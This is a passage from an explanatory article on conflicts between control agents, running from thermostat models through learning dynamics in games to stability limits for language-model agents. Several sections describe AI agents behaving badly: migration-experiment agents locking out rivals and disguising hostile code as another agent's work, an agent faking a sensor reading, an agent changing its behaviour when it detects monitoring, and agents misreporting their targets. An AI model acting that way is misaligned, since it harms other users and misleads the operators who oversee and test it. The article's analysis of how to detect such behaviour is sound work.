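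The faster version reconstructed the graph with an F1 score of 1.0, meaning that it reported every real link and no false ones. The earlier method also scored 1.0 but needed more training. For implicit conflicts, it took a median of 208 passes through the data, compared with 15 for the faster version.

These perfect scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform on real networks. The data were artificial, with four programs, seven settings and four performance measures. The researchers also trained the model on the correct answers for all 28 possible links between settings and measures, which an operator would not have, though the model worked out the links among the settings and among the measures without such answers. Santos and colleagues leave trials on a working network to future research.

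Finding a link does not by itself identify the program at fault. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes newer methods that try to find both. One, GRAPHICA, predicts the type of conflict and identifies the programs that cause it. Another estimates how much each setting affects performance.

### Why correlation can miss a controlled variable

Some detectors look for correlated quantities, which rise and fall together. This works badly when agents control a variable well, because the variable hardly changes. Viewers of the rubber-band video had the same problem with the knot.

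Better control of the room's temperature weakens the correlation between the measured temperature and each agent's output, because measurement errors hide more of the remaining variation. Suppose the uncontrolled temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Two agents, each with a gain of 10, reduce that to 0.14 degrees. If the analyst's thermometer has random errors of about 0.5 degrees, the correlation is only about −0.27. With a single agent at a gain of 1, the standard deviation would be 1.5 degrees and the correlation would be −0.95.

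The minus sign could also lead a careless analyst to conclude that the heater cools the room. It appears because agents heat more on cold days, so high heating goes with low temperatures.

Correlating the agents' outputs with each other does not reveal the conflict either. When the uncontrolled temperature drops by 5 degrees, agent 1 cools by 2.4 units less and agent 2 heats by 2.4 units more. Both outputs rise by the same amount, so their correlation is +1 and the agents appear to cooperate. Correlation ignores average levels, and this conflict appears only in the average outputs, which are −14.3 for agent 1 and 25.7 for agent 2.

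A detector that looks for instability would also miss the conflict over the room's temperature, because the temperature varies less with two opposed agents than with either one alone. *Misconfiguration in O-RAN* (2024), for example, proposes a program that looks for unusual variation in a network's performance. It could catch two programs that keep switching a setting back and forth.

Deliberately changing one agent's target gives better evidence. When the operator raises agent 1's target by a degree, agent 1's output rises by 5.2 units, agent 2's falls by 4.8, and the room warms by 0.48 degrees. The measured effect of heating now has the correct sign, and the opposite movements show that both agents are controlling the same temperature. The warming is about as large as the typical error of the analyst's thermometer, so a single reading could miss it. Averaging 50 independent readings before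 the change and 50 after would reduce the uncertainty in the measured rise to about 0.1 degrees.

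## How far control models describe learned agents

The settling-value formula describes each climate agent with two numbers, its gain and its target. This fully describes a proportional thermostat, because an engineer built both numbers into it. A **learned agent** gets its behaviour from training instead. A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule for choosing actions, shaped by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. An agent based on a language model chooses actions by processing instructions, messages and records of its past actions. Neither kind of agent necessarily contains a number that works as a gain or a target.

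### Four assumptions

The formula assumes that each agent has a fixed target, always responds to the same error in the same way, acts only through the shared variable, and has no model of the other agents. With gains of 10 and targets of 20 and 24, it predicts 21.43 degrees and outputs of −14.3 and 25.7. The table shows what happens if agent 1 breaks one assumption at a time while agent 2 stays the same.

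| Assumption | How agent 1 breaks it | Settling value | Outputs of agents 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed target | gradually moves its target to the current temperature | 22.73 | 0 and 12.7 |
| Steady response to error | heats by 9.1 units whatever the temperature | 23.55 | 9.1 and 4.5 |
| Action only through the shared variable | makes the shared thermometer read 1.5 degrees too high | 20.00 | −15 and 25 |
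| No model of other agents | allows for agent 2's reaction | 22.52 | −2.3 and 14.8 |

A reinforcement-learning policy has no stored target. Its designer specifies a reward, and training determines the temperature at which the policy stops heating. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, warn that a poorly defined reward can lead to unintended behaviour, so this temperature may differ from what the designer intended. It stays the same once training ends, whereas a language-model agent can drop its target in the middle of a task, as the Go and TypeScript agents did in Anthropic's migration experiment after losing the tournament. If a climate agent dropped its target in this way, agent 2 would control the room alone.

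The second row of the table can result from training that seems successful. Suppose agent 1 trains alone in a room that is always at 10 degrees without heating, with the same cost as in the earlier game and a weight of 0.1 on effort. The best output is then 9.1 units. A policy that always heats by 9.1 units uses no feedback, but it earns the same reward as a proportional agent with a gain of 10. The two policies behave differently only when something else, such as agent 2, changes the temperature. Varying the uncontrolled temperature during training would prevent the agent from settling on the constant policy.

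Language models can respond unsteadily for other reasons, such as the amount of history in their input. In Liu and colleagues' version of the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B's claims depended heavily on how many earlier rounds its input included.

Designers normally choose which actions a reinforcement-learning policy can take, so they can limit a climate policy to controlling its heater. A language-model agent that can run commands has many more options, including locking out a rival, as some migration agents did. Much less access could break the third assumption. If agent 1 could warm the shared sensor by 1.5 degrees, it would bring the room to exactly 20, and agent 2 would respond correctly to a false reading.

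A policy that trained alongside another agent may have adapted to that agent's reactions without containing an explicit model of it. Language-model agents can reason about one another explicitly. The migration agents interpreted setbacks as deliberate obstruction, and the two agents in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game matched each other's restraint. In the room, agent 1 has little reason to add more cooling if it allows for agent 2's reaction.

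In every row except the third, less heating and cooling cancels out than the formula predicts, so a learned agent can make a conflict milder as well as worse.

### Agents that learn at the same time

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually assume a stationary environment, as Maisonhaute and colleagues explain, meaning that the same action in the same situation has the same consequences over time. Two agents that learn at once break this assumption for each other. When agent 2 has a gain of 10, an extra unit of cooling from agent 1 lowers the temperature by 0.09 degrees. If agent 2 learns to use a gain of 1, the same unit lowers it by 0.5 degrees. Agent 1 then has to learn again, and its new behaviour changes what agent 2 should do.

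Suppose the climate agents keep their targets of 20 and 24 and learn only their gains, with a weight of 0.1 on effort. Agent 1's cost is lowest when

k1 = 10/(1 + k2)

and the same rule with the gains exchanged holds for agent 2. An agent that trains alone faces no other gain and learns a gain of 10. If the two then train together, each adjusting to the other's last gain, both gains go from 10 to 0.9, 5.2, 1.6 and 3.8, and eventually approach 2.7. The room settles at 20.13 degrees, with agent 1 cooling by only 0.3 units and agent 2 heating by 10.5. The total cost is 26, compared with 95 when both gains are 10.

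The settling-value formula still gives the right temperature with the new gains, but it would be wrong by 1.3 degrees with the gains from solo training.

Learning converges in this example, and it would still converge if the agents learned at different speeds. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) studied two players who each adjust one number to lower their own loss, in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*. They found that the stable points of learning and the Nash equilibria do not always coincide, but that a point that is both remains stable when the players learn at different rates.

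#### Learning that never settles

Convergence can fail when each agent has more than one number to learn. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies players who jointly control a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the players' outputs. Each player's cost is quadratic in the state and its own output. The players use the policy-gradient method, in which each repeatedly changes its gains slightly in the direction that lowers its own cost, given the others' current gains.

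Mazumdar and colleagues proved that this process can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, provided the starting states vary in every direction. But the players may never reach one, because an equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, which attracts them from some directions and repels them in others. Players who start near such an equilibrium almost never converge to it, however small their steps.

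To find out how common this is, the researchers generated games with two players and a state of two numbers, such as the temperatures of two connected rooms. They drew 1,000 random systems for each combination of costs and influences. Depending on the combination, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that the players would not reach by learning. In two of these games, the players started close to the equilibrium, but their gains moved away from it and entered a repeating cycle. The average over time did not match the equilibrium either.

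The two players in these games share a target, a state of zero, but they weight the parts of the state differently, and that is enough to prevent them from settling. The percentages come from randomly drawn numbers, so they do not measure how often the problem would occur in real equipment.

Learning does converge in other games of this kind. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that specially designed gradient methods converge when one player's loss is the other's gain. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) gives an example in which three players using ordinary policy gradient reach their equilibrium.

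Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) responded to the negative result in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium in N-player General-sum Linear-quadratic Games*. They proved that players converge to the equilibrium if the game has a fixed length and a unique equilibrium, and if random noise disturbs the state strongly enough. The players use natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how much the state varies, but the result also extends to the ordinary method. Noise moves players out of the traps that Mazumdar and colleagues found and smooths the costs. It can come from the system itself or from the players deliberately varying their actions. When Hambly and colleagues repeated the earlier set-up as a game of fixed length, the players reached the equilibrium, given suitable starting policies and step sizes.

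In *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games*, uz Zaman, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that the noise requirement is a special case of a broader condition, which noise alone may not satisfy. They penalize players, with weight τ, for departing from a fixed random policy. If τ is large enough, the game has one equilibrium and the players converge to it.

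In the room, this penalty has the same effect on average outputs as raising the weight on effort from ρ to ρ + τ/2. With ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, a gain of 10 falls to 5, and agent 1's cooling falls from 14.3 units to 4.5. The penalty therefore changes the game as well as the learning, and the agents settle more reliably partly because their gains are lower.

#### A limit on agents with private payoffs

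A more general obstacle arises when agents do not know one another's payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule "uncoupled" if an agent's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on others' payoffs. They studied smooth, deterministic rules that respond only to the current state, and proved that no uncoupled rule of this kind is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one.

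In one of their examples, two players each choose a point on a disc. Near the centre, each does best by being twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. The only equilibrium has both players at the centre. A player who doesn't know the other's payoffs can't tell whether the other has a reason to stay put. If the other does stay put, reaching equilibrium requires moving twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. When both players follow this rule, they push each other away from the centre.

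The climate agents are an exception to this result. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can guarantee convergence in special families of games, such as two-person potential games. The two agents play a game of this type because both agents' choices lower the same function, Φ.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) later showed that players can reach equilibrium in a wider class of games by using random choice and a memory of two rounds. Each player has a finite number of options. It repeats its last choice if no player changed its choice between the last two rounds and its own was a best response to the others. Otherwise it chooses at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise, the players eventually reach one and stay there. Remembering only one round is not enough in general.

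This guarantee may have little practical value because the players search at random. Suppose two climate agents each have 100 possible outputs and only one pair is an equilibrium. They have to hit that pair twice in a row by chance, which takes roughly 100 million rounds, or about 190 years at one round a minute.

None of these results applies to agents that have stopped learning. A policy with frozen parameters is a fixed rule, however complicated, and two such policies can settle in the same way as two thermostats. Developers usually keep a language model's parameters fixed while people use it, but its behaviour can still change. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the input. An agent that keeps notes on each day's events could therefore change its gain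 without retraining.

### A stability budget for an agent that changes itself

Control theorists have begun to include such changes in their models. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) defines an agent's level of agency by what the agent can change while running. The agent bases its decisions on measurements, memory, tool results, and messages from people or other agents.

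| Level | What the agent can also change | Example for a climate agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing | keeps a fixed gain and target |
| 2 | its parameters and memory | raises its gain after a cold week |
| 3 | which controller or tool it uses | switches from proportional to integral control |
| 4 | how its components fit together | adds a weather forecast to its calculations |
| 5 | its goals and design | changes its target from 20 to 22 |

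Their stability theorems start from the rate γ at which the system would return to rest if the agent changed nothing about itself. Each kind of change uses up part of this margin. For an agent that adapts its parameters and switches between controllers, the average time between switches, T, has to satisfy

T > ln ν/(γ − A)

Here ν is the factor by which a switch can set the system back, and A is the part of the margin that adaptation uses up. The full theorem also subtracts terms for delays, changing goals and changes to the agent's workflow. The system is stable if the remaining margin is positive.

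Eslami and Yu simulated a system with two controllers, each stable alone. Without adaptation or delay, the formula required at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If adaptation used up half the margin, the required time would double to 2.6 seconds. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an agent that violates it may still be stable.

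Even the full theorem covers changing goals only if the goal variables settle along with the rest of the system, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps finding new targets.

Applying the theorems requires limits that hold in every state and for any information the agent might receive. An engineer can work these out for a written control rule, but Eslami and Yu acknowledge that verifying them "may be nontrivial" for large language models. They leave methods for estimating the limits to future research.

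One method for preventing rapid switching in control models is difficult to apply to learned agents. The agent calculates a score and switches one way when the score rises above h and the other way when it falls below −h. If the score can't change faster than M, the time between switches is at least 2h/M. For a score based on room temperature, with h set at 1 degree and M at 0.5 degrees a minute, that is at least four minutes. A language model's assessment of a situation can reverse after a single message, so there may be no useful value for M.

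The theorems also cover only one agent. In a group, one agent may control how fast parameters adapt while another controls the switching, so neither can check their combined effect. Climate agents with delayed readings have the same problem, since none can calculate the sum of all the agents' gains. Eslami and Yu suggest that agents could share a stability budget or answer to a supervisor, but they leave this to later work too. Neither approach would necessarily end a conflict over targets. The room at 21.43 degrees is stable, but the agents still waste 28.6 units of output.

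### Language-model error as a disturbance

In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend a more limited role for the language model, as a slow supervisor that sets targets, gains or limits for a fast conventional controller. Engineers can then treat many of the model's faults as familiar problems: slow answers as delays, failed requests as lost messages, and hallucinations (false but plausible answers) as disturbances.

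Du and Chan treat the supervisor's setting as the ideal setting plus an error. They assume an upper limit on the probability of an error above any given size, although large errors may be fairly common. If the errors meet this assumption and the conventional controller can tolerate disturbances, the temperature should stay within some distance of its intended value. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own proof.

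A probability limit can be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a language model sets agent 1's target every five minutes, and once in 1,000 times it sends the target in Fahrenheit, as 68 instead of 20. That would happen every three or four days. With gains of 10 and enough power, the room would then heat to 44 degrees Celsius.

If the thermostat rejects any target outside 16 to 26 degrees, the largest error in a target is 6 degrees, which moves the room temperature by at most 2.9 degrees. The thermostat enforces this limit, so the limit holds even if the language model is unreliable.

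Errors also need to be reasonably independent. Random mistakes partly cancel out over time, but a lasting misunderstanding has the same effect as a different target. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistake. The room warms by 0.48 degrees if one supervisor sets its target a degree too high, and by 0.95 if both do.

Conflict between agents does not fit this account well, because each supervisor's ideal setting depends on what its own user wants. If one user wants 20 degrees and another wants 24, two perfect supervisors would make no errors, but their controllers would still work against each other. Locking out a rival does not fit either, because it is not an error of any size in a target.

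### Testing the simple model on learned agents

A control model only needs to describe some of what an agent could do. For example, a policy that behaves strangely at 40 degrees may still act like a proportional controller between 18 and 25. People are also learned agents and can break all four assumptions. Even so, Willett and colleagues' control model closely reproduced a person's pen movements. The person had one clear instruction and the recording was short, so this is evidence only for a narrow range of behaviour.

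Some predictions need hardly any information about how agents make decisions. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, calculating regrowth was enough to predict when the energy reserve would start to shrink, whichever language model managed it.

The simple model can also be clearly wrong, which makes it useful. An explanation based on what the agents were thinking can often fit any result after the event, whereas a predicted temperature of 21.43 degrees can fail. An operator could test it as follows:

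1. Stop the agents from learning, if possible. Run each one alone, heat or cool the room artificially, and record the agent's output at different temperatures.
2. Estimate each agent's gain and target from these records.
3. Write down the predicted temperature and outputs for the two agents together.
4. Run them together several times, from hot and cold starts, and compare.

The solo runs have to cover the temperatures that the pair will produce. In a room that would otherwise be at 10 degrees, agent 1 alone settles at 19.09 degrees and never needs to cool. To see how it behaves at 21.43 degrees, where the pair settles, the operator has to add enough heat to raise the uncontrolled temperature to 35.7 degrees. That is the original 10 degrees plus the 25.7 units of heating that agent 2 would supply. To test agent 2 alone at 21.43 degrees, the operator has to lower the uncontrolled temperature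 to −4.3 degrees.

If the estimated gains are accurate to within 10 per cent, the predicted temperature is between 21.2 and 21.6 degrees. A result of 23.55 would contradict this and might mean that agent 1 was not responding to errors. If the agents continue to learn, the temperature should drift towards 20.13 as their gains fall. Comparing outputs is just as important as comparing temperatures, because targets of 18 and 26 would also give a temperature of 21.43.

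Another run can show whether agent 1 is responding to agent 2 or only to the temperature. The operator replaces agent 2 with a simple controller that has the same gain and target, and conceals the change from agent 1. If agent 1 behaves differently when it has information that another learned agent is present, its gain and target do not fully describe its behavior.

Brach del Prever and colleagues published a test of this general kind, comparing predicted and measured results for two radio network programs. But they based their predictions on how often each program had chosen each setting, not on how it responded to errors.

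The experiments with language models on fisheries, shared capacity and code migration compare groups with one another or with a theoretical benchmark. They are not an equivalent test, because they do not predict a group's result from measurements of each agent alone.

### Agents that react to diagnosis

An agent that behaves differently during a test can make its measured gain meaningless. Suppose agent 1 detects that an operator is logging its output and cuts its gain from 10 to 2.5. It then cools by 5.6 units instead of 14.3, and the conflict looks much milder than it is. The room also warms from 21.43 degrees to 22.22, so an operator with temperature records from before the test could notice the change. The agent would find it even harder to disguise a month's energy bill.

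This could happen with current models, because Anthropic reports evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. An operator therefore can't assume that the model's behaviour in an obvious test is typical, although the awareness doesn't prove that the model would hide a conflict.

An agent can also invalidate a test without recognising that it is being tested. If the operator switches agent 2 off for long enough, an agent 1 that is still learning will adapt to being alone, and its gain will rise from 2.7 towards 10. The operator would then measure a gain that the test had created. A frozen policy can also give misleading results if the test produces temperatures that did not occur in its training.

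Tests done in stages are unreliable when agents change tactics between stages. An operator might measure agent 1 in the morning and agent 2 in the afternoon, but by then agent 1 may have switched from cooling the air to interfering with the thermometer. Records that the agents can't alter would help, though they have to cover every channel an agent might use. In the migration experiment, some agents disguised hostile code as another agent's work, so an operator relying on a log of apparent authorship would have blamed the wrong agent.

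Asking agents about their targets is quick, but the answers may be unreliable if they affect the result. Suppose the operator replaces both climate agents with one controller and sets its target to the average of the two they report. If both answer honestly, the average is 22 degrees. If agent 1 reports 16 instead, the average falls to 20, its real target. Agent 2 could respond by reporting 32, which would raise the average to 24, its own real target. The Rust agent in the migration experiment had a similar opportunity when it proposed a contest that it expected to win.

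With three agents, the operator could use the middle answer instead of the average. If the real targets are 20, 22 and 24, agent 1 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the middle answer is still 22. This works only if the agents don't coordinate their answers and can't override the controller afterwards.

Ordinary disturbances may be the safest test. A cold night changes the uncontrolled temperature whether or not anyone is studying the agents, so an agent has no reason to treat it as an inspection. An operator who routinely records temperatures and outputs can estimate each agent's gain and target from a few such nights. These estimates will be less precise than those from a deliberate test, and they won't show how the agents would behave in a heatwave.
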